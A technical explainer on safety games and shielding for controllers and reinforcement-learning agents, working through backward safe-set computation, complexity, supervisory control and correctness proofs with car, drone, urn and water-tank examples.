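# Safe sets and shielding: finding and avoiding the states from which an adversary can force failure

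## What makes a state unsafe before anything has gone wrong?

Safe sets and shielding are methods for keeping a system from failing when its controller does not decide everything that happens. The system may be a car on a wet road, a drone in wind or a computer program that learns by trial and error. Its *safe set* contains every state from which the controller can avoid failure for ever, whatever the surroundings do. A *shield* is a component that lets an agent take only actions that are safe according to a model of the surroundings and a specification of what counts as failure. Control engineers and computer scientists developed these ideas partly independently, so the terminology is inconsistent. The computer scientists' version is based on the theory of games on graphs. Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues (2023), in *Games on Graphs*, trace those games to the study of automata and logic,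 from which they spread to program verification and to synthesis (the automatic construction of a program from a description of what it must do).

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a car heading for a cliff. The paper gives no figures, but suppose the car is 60 metres from the edge and travelling at 30 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 6 metres per second every second. A car with speed $v$ and braking $b$ needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop, which here is $900/12 = 75$. Even if the driver brakes as hard as possible from this instant, the car will go over the edge at about 13 metres per second. The state is therefore already unsafe, although the car is still on the road and undamaged. A monitor that checks only whether the car will fall within the next tenth of a second will not raise an alarm yet, because the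 car covers just 3 metres in that time. If the driver does not brake, the alarm will come almost two seconds later, too late to be useful.

Whether a state is unsafe depends on speed as well as position. At 20 metres per second, the same brakes stop a car 60 metres from the edge in about 33 metres. Safety also depends on things the driver doesn't control, such as the road surface. On a wet road the brakes may slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second, which increases the stopping distance from 30 metres per second to 112.5 metres. Suppose the car is travelling at that speed 100 metres from the edge, and the driver cannot tell how wet the road ahead is. The car may or may not stop in time. The theory handles such cases by assuming that an imaginary opponent, the *adversary*, controls the uncertain factor and always picks what is worst for the controller. The adversary would choose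 the wet road, where the car cannot stop within 100 metres, so the state is already unsafe.

### Three classes of states

A *safety game* makes this idea precise. Each *state* of the game records everything that affects what can happen next. In each state, the controller picks an *action* and the adversary picks one of the outcomes the model allows for that action. Play then moves to the resulting state and continues forever. Some states are *unsafe*, meaning that they are themselves failures, such as a car being over the edge or a drone having hit a wall. The controller wins if play never visits an unsafe state. A *strategy* is a rule that fixes a player's choice in every situation that can arise. A controller's strategy is winning from a given state if it keeps play out of the unsafe states whatever the adversary does.

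A state is *dangerous* if it is not itself unsafe but the adversary can force a visit to an unsafe state from it, whatever the controller does. It is *safe* if the controller has a winning strategy from it. The safe states together form the safe set, which game theorists know as the winning region. No state falls between dangerous and safe. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, rely here on a standard theorem about finite games in which the players take turns and see everything: from each state, exactly one of the two has a winning strategy. (Turn-taking matters for this. In rock-paper-scissors, where both players move at once, neither has one.)

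A state is unsafe if the adversary can force failure from it whatever the controller does; the mere possibility of failure is not enough. The *reachable set* of a starting state contains every state that can occur from it under some choices of controller and adversary. The bottom of the cliff is in the reachable set of every car on the road towards it, since a driver could choose to go over, but most of those cars are in safe states because their drivers can still avoid the edge.

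The standard small example is a drone that delivers packages among buildings. It comes from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey article in *Communications of the ACM*. The map is a grid of cells, the drone can fly north, east, south or west, and a south-west wind may push it off course to the north-east. Cells 5A and 5B contain a building, so they are unsafe. Cell 4A lies just west of 5A and is empty. In the fragment of the model that the article spells out, a drone in 4A has two actions, with these outcomes:

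| Action in cell 4A | The wind leaves the drone on course | The wind pushes the drone north-east |
|---|---|---|
| North | 4B, no building | 5B, collision |
| East | 5A, collision | 5B, collision |

Moving east leads to a collision whatever the wind does. Moving north avoids one only if there is no gust, but the adversary controls the wind and chooses the gust. Since the adversary can force a collision after either action, 4A is unsafe even though a drone hovering there hasn't hit anything. Whether 4A is safe depends on the available actions as well as the wind. It would be safe if the drone could also move west and reach a safe cell whatever the wind did.

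A drone in 3A, the cell west of 4A, that flies east in calm air arrives in 4A, so it can make the mistake that loses the game on a step with no gust and no building nearby. The map in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes dangerous cells from which the wind needs two or three steps to force a collision. Finding all the dangerous cells requires searching backward from the unsafe states, because checking only the next step would miss some.

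Control engineers draw the same line for systems that move continuously through space. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the state changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t),$$

where $u_t$ is the controller's input and $d_t$ is a disturbance from a bounded set $\mathcal{D}$. The "maximal robust safe set" contains each starting state for which some control policy keeps the system out of the failure set for all time, under every disturbance that $\mathcal{D}$ allows. One can also attach numbers to the classes, as *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) does. A margin function is negative exactly in the failure states. A second function, the value, gives the margin that the controller can still secure against the worst disturbance, and it is negative wherever such a disturbance makes failure unavoidable.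 For the car at 60 metres the margin might be the distance to the edge, a comfortable 60, while the value is already below zero. A positive margin with a negative value is the mark of a dangerous state.

The controller's limits are a large part of why a state can be unsafe before anything has gone wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) separates a "constraint set", the states that would count as safe if the controller had no limitations, from the smaller safe set that takes those limitations into account. With infinitely strong brakes, for example, every point short of a cliff would be safe.

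Terminology varies across the literature. Alshiekh and colleagues use "safe states" for all states that are not yet failures, including dangerous ones, and "winning region" for the safe set. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, reserve "dangerous" for a state in which every action exceeds a chosen limit on risk, which is a related but different idea.

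### Rules that need a memory

Entering a cell with a building in it is a failure visible in a single snapshot. Many requirements instead concern a stretch of time, and the game can handle them if they are *safety properties*. A trace is the record of everything that happens in a run. A requirement is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the requirement. "The tank never holds less than one litre" is a safety property. So is "every request gets an answer within five time units", because once five units have passed without an answer, nothing later can undo the violation. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety property, because the drone might still arrive however long it has wandered, so no finite record proves a violation. Adding a deadline of 30 minutes turns this requirement into a safety property.

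Since a violation of a safety property happens at a definite moment, it should be possible to represent it as arrival in an unsafe state. The obstacle is that the state may not hold the relevant history. Alshiekh and colleagues work through a hot-water tank of 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, half of the valve rule reads

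$$G\big((\mathit{open} \wedge X\,\mathit{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\mathit{close} \wedge XXX\,\mathit{close})\big).$$

$G$ means "at every moment" and each $X$ moves one second ahead, so the formula requires that a valve which is open now and closed in one second is still closed in two seconds and in three. The other half is the same with "open" and "closed" swapped. If we know only that the tank holds 50 litres and the valve is open, we can't tell whether closing it is allowed, because that depends on when the valve opened.

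The remedy is to attach a small automaton, a device with a few internal states that reads the run second by second and stores only the history needed to check the rule. The valve rule needs six ordinary states: open for one second, open for two, open for three or more, and the same three for closed. If the valve has been open for one second, keeping it open moves the automaton to "open for two", while closing it moves the automaton to an extra state that means the rule is broken. If the valve has been open for three seconds or more, closing it is harmless and moves the automaton to "closed for one second". The automaton never leaves the broken-rule state, because a violation can't be undone.

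If the tank and the automaton run side by side, each pair (water level, automaton state) can be treated as a single state of a larger game, called their *product*. In the product, the valve rule becomes a ban on pairs containing the broken-rule state. It no longer refers to the past, so it is the same kind of rule as "do not be in cell 5A". The game is larger because every water level now appears once for each condition of the valve. The product that Alshiekh and colleagues build has 602 states after they merge all failures into one state and all departures from the assumed behaviour of the tank into another. Six valve conditions at each of a hundred water levels, plus those two states, would give that number.

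Some dangers are visible in the product but not in the water level alone. Suppose a tank holds 96 litres and its valve has been open for one second. The rule keeps the valve open for two more seconds, so the adversary can set the inflow to 2 litres per second and the outflow to zero, and the tank reaches 100 litres, which the specification forbids. The state is dangerous because the controller can prevent this only by closing the valve early, which breaks the valve rule. If the valve has already been open for three seconds or more at 96 litres, the controller can close it and stop the inflow. In the first case, the mistake was opening the valve at 94 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues report that their shield prevents the valve from being opened above 93 litres, which agrees with the arithmetic, since $93 + 3 \times 2 = 99$.

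### Why the environment counts as hostile

Treating the wind as an adversary may seem odd, since wind doesn't aim at buildings. Reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from rewards by trial and error, usually uses a milder model called a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP lists the states, the actions available in each, and the probability with which each action leads to each next state. In the drone's MDP, flying north from 4A leads to 4B with probability $p$ and into the building at 5B with probability $1-p$. To turn the MDP into a safety game, we remove the probabilities and let the adversary choose among the possible outcomes.

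One reason for doing so, given in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is that there may not be enough data to estimate the probabilities. It is much easier to learn that gusts occur over a street than how often they occur, and the game requires only the first fact. Its guarantee then holds for every value of $p$, and also for winds that no single $p$ describes, such as one that blows only when the drone is in a narrow gap. In other cases the environment is hostile, or behaves much as if it were. Hsain and Almuhammadi apply safety games to the defence of computer networks, where an attacker studies the defender's habits.

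Overstating the adversary's powers is also a safe error. Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that taking options away from the adversary never shrinks the safe set and may enlarge it, because a strategy that defeats every behaviour in a set also defeats every behaviour in any subset of it. A modeller who is unsure whether some gust is possible can therefore include it, which may restrict the controller but will not make it less safe. Ehlers (2019) accordingly notes in *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems*, a set of lecture slides, that the model of the environment may be an over-approximation. Overstating the controller's own options is unsafe, however, because if the model includes a manoeuvre that the drone cannot perform, dangerous states will be classified as safe.

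The method ignores how likely a gust is. It treats cell 4A as dangerous whether the wind strikes on every second flight or once in a million, and the survey acknowledges that this can be too conservative. For a single short mission, that is a good reason to set a numerical limit on risk instead of an absolute ban. Ignoring likelihood is easier to justify when the drone must stay safe *for ever*, because an event with a small fixed chance at each attempt is almost certain to happen given enough attempts. If the chance of a gust is one in a hundred per flight, a drone that flies north from 4A five hundred times will hit the building at least once with a probability of more than 99 per cent.

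The adversary must be limited in some way. If other aircraft can appear anywhere at any speed, no drone in the air is safe and the safe set is empty. Every worst-case guarantee therefore covers only the behaviours that somebody chose to include. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, the bounded set $\mathcal{D}$ specifies these behaviours, and together with the other modelling assumptions it defines the operating conditions under which the guarantee should hold. For the car, the behaviours were braking strengths from 4 to 6 metres per second every second, which did not include braking on ice.

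## How are the states an adversary can exploit found and removed?

Once a model specifies what the adversary may do, a computer can find the dangerous states by starting from the unsafe ones and working backward. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (Geeraerts, Goossens and Stainer, 2014) uses a game small enough to solve on paper. The controller and the adversary take turns moving one or two balls from a heap of eight into an urn that starts empty, and whoever moves the last ball loses. Let $C_k$ be the position with $k$ balls in the urn and the controller to move, and $A_k$ the position with $k$ balls in the urn and the adversary to move. The only unsafe position is $A_8$, which arises when the controller has just moved the last ball.

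Call a position *lost* if it is unsafe or dangerous. An adversary position is lost as soon as one of its moves leads to a lost position, because the adversary will choose that move. A controller position is lost only when all of its moves do. Applying these two rules again and again gives the following rounds:

| Round | Newly lost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $A_8$ | The controller has moved the last ball |
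| 1 | $C_7$ | The controller must move the last ball |
| 2 | $A_5$, $A_6$ | The adversary can bring the urn to 7 |
| 3 | $C_4$ | Both moves lead to $A_5$ or $A_6$ |
| 4 | $A_2$, $A_3$ | The adversary can bring the urn to 4 |
| 5 | $C_1$ | Both moves lead to $A_2$ or $A_3$ |
| 6 | $A_0$ | The adversary can bring the urn to 1 |
| 7 | none | |

Round 7 finds no new states, so the search stops. The controller is safe if it always leaves 1, 4 or 7 balls in the urn. Starting from an empty urn, it adds one ball. After that, it adds two balls whenever the adversary adds one, and one ball whenever the adversary adds two.

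For a general game, let $U$ be the set of unsafe states, $S_C$ the states where the controller moves and $S_A$ those where the adversary moves. A *successor* of a state is any state one move away, and every state has at least one (a finished game simply stays where it is). The search starts with $L_0 = U$ and repeats

$$L_{i+1} = L_i \cup \{s \in S_A : \text{some successor of } s \text{ is in } L_i\} \cup \{s \in S_C : \text{every successor of } s \text{ is in } L_i\}$$

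until a round changes nothing. Game theorists call the result the *attractor* of $U$. As Geeraerts and colleagues note, $L_i$ contains the states from which the adversary can force failure in at most $i$ moves. $C_4$ enters in round 3, and from there the adversary needs three moves at most. The rounds also give the adversary its strategy, which is to move to a state that an earlier round added.

### The same set as a fixpoint

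We can run the same computation on the states that survive. For a set $X$, the *controllable predecessor* $\mathrm{CPre}(X)$ contains the states from which the controller can ensure that the next state lies in $X$:

$$\mathrm{CPre}(X) = \{s \in S_C : \text{some successor of } s \text{ is in } X\} \cup \{s \in S_A : \text{every successor of } s \text{ is in } X\}.$$

Let $\mathit{Safe}$ contain every state that is not unsafe, dangerous states included. In the lecture slides *Reactive Synthesis* (2024), Könighofer starts with $X_0 = \mathit{Safe}$ and computes

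$$X_{i+1} = \mathit{Safe} \cap \mathrm{CPre}(X_i)$$

until the set stops shrinking. $X_i$ contains the states from which the controller can avoid failure for at least $i$ moves. It is the complement of $L_i$, since a controller state drops out of $\mathrm{CPre}(X_i)$ exactly when all its successors are in $L_i$, and an adversary state drops out when at least one is.

The final set satisfies $X = \mathit{Safe} \cap \mathrm{CPre}(X)$, so a further round leaves it unchanged. Such a set is called a *fixpoint*. The equation usually has several solutions, and the empty set is always one of them because no state has a successor in it. The safe set is the *greatest* fixpoint, the solution that contains all the others. The iteration finds it because it begins with every candidate and removes a state only when the controller can no longer keep the next state inside the set.

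### What the computation costs

A direct implementation of the formula checks every move in every round. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) gives the running time as $O(|V| \cdot |E|)$ for a graph with $|V|$ states and $|E|$ moves, since there may be as many rounds as states. Suppose a gale carries a drone along a corridor of a million cells towards a hole, with one move from each cell. Each round removes one more cell, so the direct method makes about a trillion checks.

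The remedy is to keep a counter for each controller state with the number of its moves that do not yet lead to a lost state:

```
lost  := all unsafe states
queue := all unsafe states
for each controller state s outside lost:
    count[s] := number of moves out of s

while queue is not empty:
    take a state t from queue
    for each state s outside lost that has a move to t:
        if s is an adversary state:
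            add s to lost and to queue
        else:
            count[s] := count[s] - 1
            if count[s] = 0:
                add s to lost and to queue

return all states outside lost
```

In the urn game, the counter of $C_4$ starts at 2. It falls to 1 when the algorithm processes $A_5$ and to 0 when it processes $A_6$, at which point $C_4$ is lost. The counter of $C_5$ also starts at 2 and falls to 1 when the algorithm processes $A_6$, but it stays there because $A_7$ is never lost.

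Each state enters the queue at most once, and the algorithm examines a move only when it removes the move's end state from the queue. It therefore examines no move twice and runs in $O(|E|)$ time, linear in the size of the graph. The corridor now takes about a million checks. The algorithm often does even less work, because, as *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) points out, it examines only moves that end in a lost state, and a state needs no counter until one of its successors is lost. Requirements beyond safety tend to take more time. *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019) lists $O(|E|)$ for safety but $O(|V| \cdot |E|)$ for games in which a player must visit some target infinitely often.

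Even a linear-time algorithm can take too long, because the graph itself may be enormous. Forty yes-or-no variables give $2^{40}$ states, about 1.1 trillion. In their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham observe that basic control problems can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states, but that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of processes. One of their examples has two users of a shared resource, each of which is idle, requesting the resource or using it, so the pair has 9 joint states. Twenty such users would have $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion.

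For this reason, practical tools often store a set *symbolically*, as a description that its members satisfy, and apply $\mathrm{CPre}$ to the whole description at once instead of listing states one by one. For example, the single description "the level is at least 4 litres" can cover 96 levels of a tank. A common data structure for storing these descriptions is the binary decision diagram, which tests one variable at a time and stores identical branches only once.

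Geeraerts and colleagues use an order on the states instead. In the urn game, two positions are comparable only if the same player is to move and the numbers of balls differ by a multiple of three. If the position with more balls is safe, so is the one with fewer. Storing $C_5$, $C_6$ and $A_7$ is therefore enough to represent all eight safe positions still in play. Such a list of states, none of which is comparable with another, is an *antichain*. They credit antichains with speed-ups of several orders of magnitude in problems such as scheduling tasks on several processors. The gain depends on the game, and the worst case remains exponential because no representation is compact for every set.

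### Who moves first

The urn game fixes whose turn it is. In many models, though, the controller and the adversary both act in the same step, so the modeller must decide which of them commits first. That decision can determine whether a state is safe. Suppose a robot must enter the left or the right corridor, and the adversary will block one of them with a cart. If the robot commits first, the adversary blocks the corridor it chose, so the state is dangerous. If the robot sees the cart before it chooses, it takes the other corridor, so the state is safe.

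In the formula, the order of moves becomes an order of quantifiers. Let $\delta(s,a,e)$ be the state that results when the controller picks $a$ and the adversary picks $e$ in state $s$. If the controller commits first, $s$ belongs to $\mathrm{CPre}(X)$ when

$$\exists a\ \forall e:\ \delta(s,a,e) \in X.$$

If the adversary commits first and the controller sees its choice, the condition is

$$\forall e\ \exists a:\ \delta(s,a,e) \in X.$$

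An action that works against every $e$ also works against each one separately, so every state that meets the first condition also meets the second. A modeller who doesn't know whether the controller will see the disturbance in time should therefore let the controller commit first. The computed set may then be smaller than necessary, but it will not contain a dangerous state on account of the order. (In the drone's cell 4A the order makes no difference, because a gust defeats both actions.)

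Two published descriptions of shielding put the moves in different orders, but both describe the same alternation of observations and actions, cut into rounds at different points. In Ehlers's slides, the controller picks an action and the environment then picks the outcome. In the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the environment moves first, but it chooses what the controller observes about the *present* state, and the outcome of the controller's action appears only in the next observation. If the environment's move in a model is instead a gust that has not yet struck, copying the second quantifier order would wrongly let the controller know about the gust before acting.

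### States that can occur

A controller doesn't need to know whether a state is safe if that state can never arise. If the controller moves first in the urn game, $C_1$ and $A_0$ cannot occur, because either would require the adversary to have moved first or the controller to have passed. Leaving out such states does not change which of the others are safe, because a state's safety depends only on the states that can follow it, and every state that can follow a reachable state is also reachable.

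One can compute the reachable set first and prune inside it, which saves work when few states are reachable. Alshiekh and colleagues instead solve the whole game and then suggest dropping the unreachable states from the finished shield. That can shorten the list further, because a controller that obeys the shield no longer makes the forbidden moves. For example, a courtyard that a drone can enter only through a dangerous cell may be safe, but a shielded drone that starts outside will never reach it. Geeraerts and colleagues adapt an algorithm that explores the game forward from the initial state and decides which states are safe as it goes, so it may never build the whole graph.

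Pruning can remove the initial state, as it does when the urn game is played with seven balls instead of eight. The unsafe position is now $A_7$, and the search goes on to mark $C_6$, $C_3$ and finally $C_0$ as lost. Other positions are still safe, but they don't help a controller that has to start from $C_0$. No strategy can guarantee success from there, and a shield has nothing to enforce. Computer scientists then call the specification *unrealizable*. In *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016) trace the opposite term, *realizable*, to work from the late 1980s.

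The designer has to change the problem. In the seven-ball game, letting the adversary begin is enough, because $A_0$ is now safe. A real system might need a different starting point, better brakes, a weaker requirement or, if the facts support it, a narrower assumption about the surroundings. The adversary's winning strategy from the failed computation produces concrete runs that end in failure, which the designer can use to find what to change.

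### The water tank by hand

The hot-water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues has more states than the urn game but needs fewer rounds. The tank must hold between 1 and 99 litres. Each second, the combined inflow and outflow raise the level by 0 to 2 litres if the valve is open and lower it by 0 to 1 litre if it is closed. To do the calculation by hand, we count in whole litres and assume that the controller sets the valve for the next second before the adversary chooses the flow.

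A state pairs a level with one of the six valve conditions, written here as "closed 1", "closed 2" and "closed 3+" after the seconds since the valve closed, and likewise for "open". In closed 1 and closed 2 the three-second rule leaves the controller just one legal choice, which is to keep the valve closed. In closed 3+ it may also open it. The backward search gives:

| Round | Lost because the tank can run dry | Lost because the tank can overflow |
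|---|---|---|
| 0 | level 0 | level 100 or more |
| 1 | level 1 in closed 1 and closed 2 | levels 98 and 99 in open 1 and open 2 |
| 2 | level 2 in closed 1 | levels 96 and 97 in open 1 |
| 3 | none | none |

The first danger is running dry. At 1 litre in closed 1 or closed 2, the valve must stay closed for another second and the adversary can drain the last litre, so the search removes both states. It keeps the state with 1 litre in closed 3+, because the controller can open the valve, after which the level cannot fall. In round 2 the search removes the state with 2 litres in closed 1, because the adversary can force it to 1 litre in closed 2. It keeps the state with 2 litres in closed 2, since the worst that can follow is 1 litre in closed 3+.

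Round 3 is a search for states that lead to 2 litres in closed 1. The controller reaches that state only by closing an open valve at 2 or 3 litres, and it can leave the valve open instead, so no further state is lost.

Overflow works the same way, with steps of 2 litres. At 98 or 99 litres in open 1 or open 2, the valve must stay open, so the adversary can raise the level to 100 or more. At 96 or 97 litres in open 1, the adversary can raise the level to 98 or 99 in open 2. A controller in open 3+ at 98 or 99 litres can close the valve and stop the rise. The search also stops in round 3, because a controller with a closed valve at 94 litres or more can leave it closed.

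The two limits follow from the table. Closing the valve at 3 litres may lead to 2 litres in closed 1, which is lost. If the controller closes it at 4 litres, the level falls at worst to 3, 2 and 1, and then the controller can open the valve again. Closing is therefore forbidden below 4 litres. Opening the valve at 94 litres may lead to 96 litres in open 1, which is lost, but opening it at 93 leads to at most 95, which is not lost. Opening is therefore forbidden above 93 litres, the same upper limit as before. Alshiekh and colleagues also report the lower limit of 4 litres for their shield.

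The adversary can force failure from only 9 of the 594 combinations of an allowed level and a valve condition, so the shield mostly works by removing actions from safe states. For example, a tank with 3 litres whose valve has been open for three seconds is in a safe state because the controller can keep the valve open. Closing the valve there is not safe, so the shield removes that action. Alshiekh and colleagues show a state of this kind in an extract from their game. Closing the valve in that state need not end in failure, since the level might stay the same for a second, but the model does not guarantee this, so the shield must disable the action.

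The shield needs to restrict only the controller's moves, not the adversary's. This matters because the shield cannot control the outflow. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) states the general fact that once the lost states are removed, no remaining adversary state has a move into them, and every remaining controller state has at least one move that avoids them.

A real sensor might report that a half-full tank has emptied within a second, which the model rules out. In the published game, Alshiekh and colleagues merge all such departures from the model into a single state, which counts as a *win* for the controller. If it counted as a loss, the adversary could win from any tank level by breaking the model's assumptions, and the safe set would be empty.

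The search ended after two productive rounds because the tank is large compared with the flows. If the tank is smaller, with allowed levels of 1 to 7 litres, a safe strategy still exists. The controller opens the valve only at 1 litre and closes it once it has been open for three seconds and the level is at least 4. With levels 1 to 6, pruning removes every state and leaves the safe set empty. Opening the valve can add 6 litres before the controller may close it again, which is too much even from 1 litre, so opening is never allowed. If the valve must stay closed, the tank can run dry, so every state with a closed valve is removed. Every state with an open valve is then removed as well, because leaving the valve open can overflow the tank and closing it leads to a state already removed.

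### The counterpart in supervisory control

Control engineers working on manufacturing and communication systems reached a similar algorithm. Ramadge and Wonham's 1987 paper *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* founded what is now called *supervisory control theory*. The system to be controlled, the *plant*, produces events such as "machine starts" and "machine breaks down". A *supervisor* observes these events and can block only the *controllable* ones. In the basic theory, it cannot make an event happen.

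Ehlers and colleagues explain the theory with a coffee machine that can grind, brew and pour. The supervisor can forbid any of these actions, but it can't stop a customer from pressing the button, so the button press is uncontrollable. Suppose the permitted recipes are one grinding step with two brewing steps, or two grinding steps with three brewing steps. After the button press, the supervisor forbids brewing because there is no ground coffee yet. After one grinding step, it permits both grinding and brewing. After two grinding steps, it forbids more grinding. It allows pouring only once a recipe is complete. Like a shield, the supervisor permits every choice that the specification allows.

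Uncontrollable events act as the adversary. If one of them leads from a state to a forbidden state, the first state must be removed too, and the same rule then applies to the states before it. Controllable events never require removing a state in this way, because the supervisor can forbid them all. This also means that safety alone is too weak a requirement. A supervisor could meet it by never letting the machine grind, brew or pour, but then the machine would never make coffee.

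The theory therefore adds a second requirement, that the controlled system be *nonblocking*. The designer *marks* the states that represent a completed task, such as the idle state after a cup of coffee. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) defines a system as nonblocking if it can reach a marked state from every reachable state. Reaching one does not have to be guaranteed. The coffee machine without a supervisor is nonblocking even though it could grind forever, because at any moment it could also pour and return to idle.

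This demand changes the algorithm, because removing a state for one reason can create a reason to remove another. Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey models a machine that is idle, working or down, with idle as the marked state. In a slightly changed version of the example, the machine must be loaded before it works, and nobody can repair it once it is down. A machine that is down is safe in the sense of a safety game, since nothing bad can happen to it any more. But it can never finish a task, so the algorithm removes the state "down". A working machine could still finish, but it might also break down, and no supervisor can prevent that, so the algorithm removes "working" too. A loaded machine then has no route back to idle, so a new check for blocking removes "loaded". The supervisor therefore keeps the machine idle by forbidding anyone to load it. If the machine also had a slow mode without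 breakdowns, the algorithm would keep idle and slow operation.

A single backward search from the forbidden states would have missed all of this. The algorithm has to alternate between removing states that can no longer reach a marked state and removing states from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed one. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) uses this nested scheme for an extended theory in which the supervisor may also force certain events. Its algorithm terminates because each further round finds at least one more bad state, and it returns an empty supervisor if no suitable one exists. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) bounds the number of rounds in the classical algorithm by the number of states in the specification automaton. If each round takes linear time, the total time can be quadratic, whereas safety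 alone takes linear time.

Computing the set of permitted behaviours is manageable once the graph is available, but finding a small controller is harder. Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* that dynamic programming, which works backward from later states to earlier ones, easily solves the supervisory control problem when the supervisor sees everything, but that finding a supervisor with the fewest states is intractable. Geeraerts and colleagues proved a related result for safety games, where a controller can store a table with one good move for each state in which its choice matters. Deciding whether a table of a given size is enough is NP-complete, so no fast general method exists unless P equals NP.

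## Why is the remaining set safe, and why is nothing removed needlessly?

The backward search removes some states and keeps a set $W$. If $W$ contained a dangerous state, a controller that relied on $W$ could be forced into failure. If the search removed a safe state, the controller would lose options for no reason. Two short proofs show that neither error occurs.

### The controller can stay inside

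When the search stops, every controller state in $W$ still has a move to a state in $W$, and every move from an adversary state in $W$ leads to a state in $W$. Another round would have removed any state that failed its condition.

From a state in $W$, the controller always picks a move that ends in $W$, and every move available to the adversary also ends in $W$. By induction, a play that starts in $W$ never leaves it. The search removed all unsafe states at the outset, so the play never visits one. In *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms*, a set that a player cannot leave is "closed" for that player, and $W$ is closed for the adversary.

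The argument also shows that the controller always has an allowed action. Alshiekh and colleagues require this of a correct shield, but simpler monitors can violate it. For example, a monitor that forbids an action only if the next state could be unsafe would let the drone fly into cell 4A. It would then have to forbid both actions available there.

### The adversary wins from every removed state

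To show that no state is removed needlessly, we give each removed state a *rank*, the number of the round in which the search removed it. Unsafe states have rank 0. *Games on Graphs: A Time-Efficient Algorithm for Solving Finite Reachability and Safety Games* (2024) uses such a function to prove that from each position, one of the two players can win.

The search removes an adversary state in round $k$ because at least one of its moves leads to a state of lower rank, and a controller state because all of its moves do. If the adversary always chooses a move that lowers the rank, the rank falls with every move, whatever the controller does. Since the rank is a whole number, it reaches 0 within $k$ moves, and a state of rank 0 is a failure.

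Every state is either in $W$ or has a rank, so one of the players has a winning strategy from it. They can't both have one, because playing the two strategies against each other would produce a run that both visits an unsafe state and avoids all of them.

Neither player needs to remember the past. From the current state alone, the controller can pick a move that stays in $W$, and the adversary can pick one that lowers the rank. Outside $W$, neither memory nor choosing moves at random would help the controller, because the adversary can lower the rank whatever the controller does. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) accordingly defines a strategy as a function of the current state alone. For a rule about timing, such as the valve rule of the water tank, the current state has to include the state of the automaton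 that stores the relevant history.

### Why there is a largest safe set

We can also obtain $W$ without ranks. A set $X$ is *controlled-invariant* if the controller can always remain in it, which in symbols is $X \subseteq \mathrm{CPre}(X)$. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two controlled-invariant sets that contain no unsafe state. From any state in $X \cup Y$, the controller can keep the next state in whichever of the two sets contains the current one, so the union is controlled-invariant too. The same reasoning works for any number of sets, so the union of all controlled-invariant sets that contain no unsafe state is the largest such set.

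This largest set is $W$. The soundness proof showed that $W$ is controlled-invariant, so it remains to check that the search never removes a member of such a set $X$. At the start, $X$ lies inside $X_0 = \mathit{Safe}$. If it lies inside $X_i$, then

$$X \subseteq \mathit{Safe} \cap \mathrm{CPre}(X) \subseteq \mathit{Safe} \cap \mathrm{CPre}(X_i) = X_{i+1}.$$

The middle step holds because a controller that can keep the next state in $X$ can also keep it in any larger set. So no round removes a state in $X$.

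The intersection of two controlled-invariant sets, unlike their union, need not be controlled-invariant. Suppose a robot at a junction must drive into the left or the right bay, where it can park forever. The junction and the left bay form a controlled-invariant set, and so do the junction and the right bay. Their intersection contains only the junction, where the robot cannot stay.

A designer may use a controlled-invariant set smaller than $W$, perhaps because $W$ takes too long to compute. The controller will still be safe as long as it starts in the smaller set, but it will have fewer options.

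### Permitting every action that stays inside

A single winning strategy would be enough to keep a system safe. A shield is supposed to leave choices open, however, so that the agent can pursue some other aim. If the controller commits to an action $a$ before the adversary picks $e$, the shield can allow in each state $s$ of $W$ the actions

$$\mathrm{Allowed}(s) = \{a : \delta(s,a,e) \in W \text{ for every } e\}.$$

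An agent that always picks from this list is safe, however it picks, because the induction above assumed only that the controller's moves stay in $W$. A shield that allows any action outside the list loses its guarantee, because at least one outcome of that action lies outside $W$, where the adversary can force failure. The rule is therefore *maximally permissive*, meaning that it forbids only the actions that every shield with a valid guarantee must forbid.

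Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, state this by comparing strategies that may permit several moves at once. One strategy subsumes another if it permits every play that the other permits, and in a safety game a single winning strategy subsumes all the other winning strategies. Brorholt and colleagues describe the same object as a union of valid shields, which allows an action if at least one of those shields allows it. The union is safe even if an agent follows different shields at different steps, because every valid shield keeps play in $W$, and from there the agent can start afresh with any of them.

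How much freedom the controller keeps depends on the game. In the urn game, exactly one of the two moves is safe in every safe position where the controller has to move, so it has no choice. In the water tank, the shield allows both valve settings at any level from 4 to 93 litres, provided the three-second rule also allows them.

In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) says that a shield *interferes* in a situation if the agent, without the shield, might choose an action that the shield forbids. A correct shield is *minimally correct* if, for every agent, it interferes only in situations where every other correct shield also interferes. Cano Córdoba proves that the maximally permissive strategy gives a minimally correct shield. This shield therefore never interferes with an agent that would be safe against every adversary without it.

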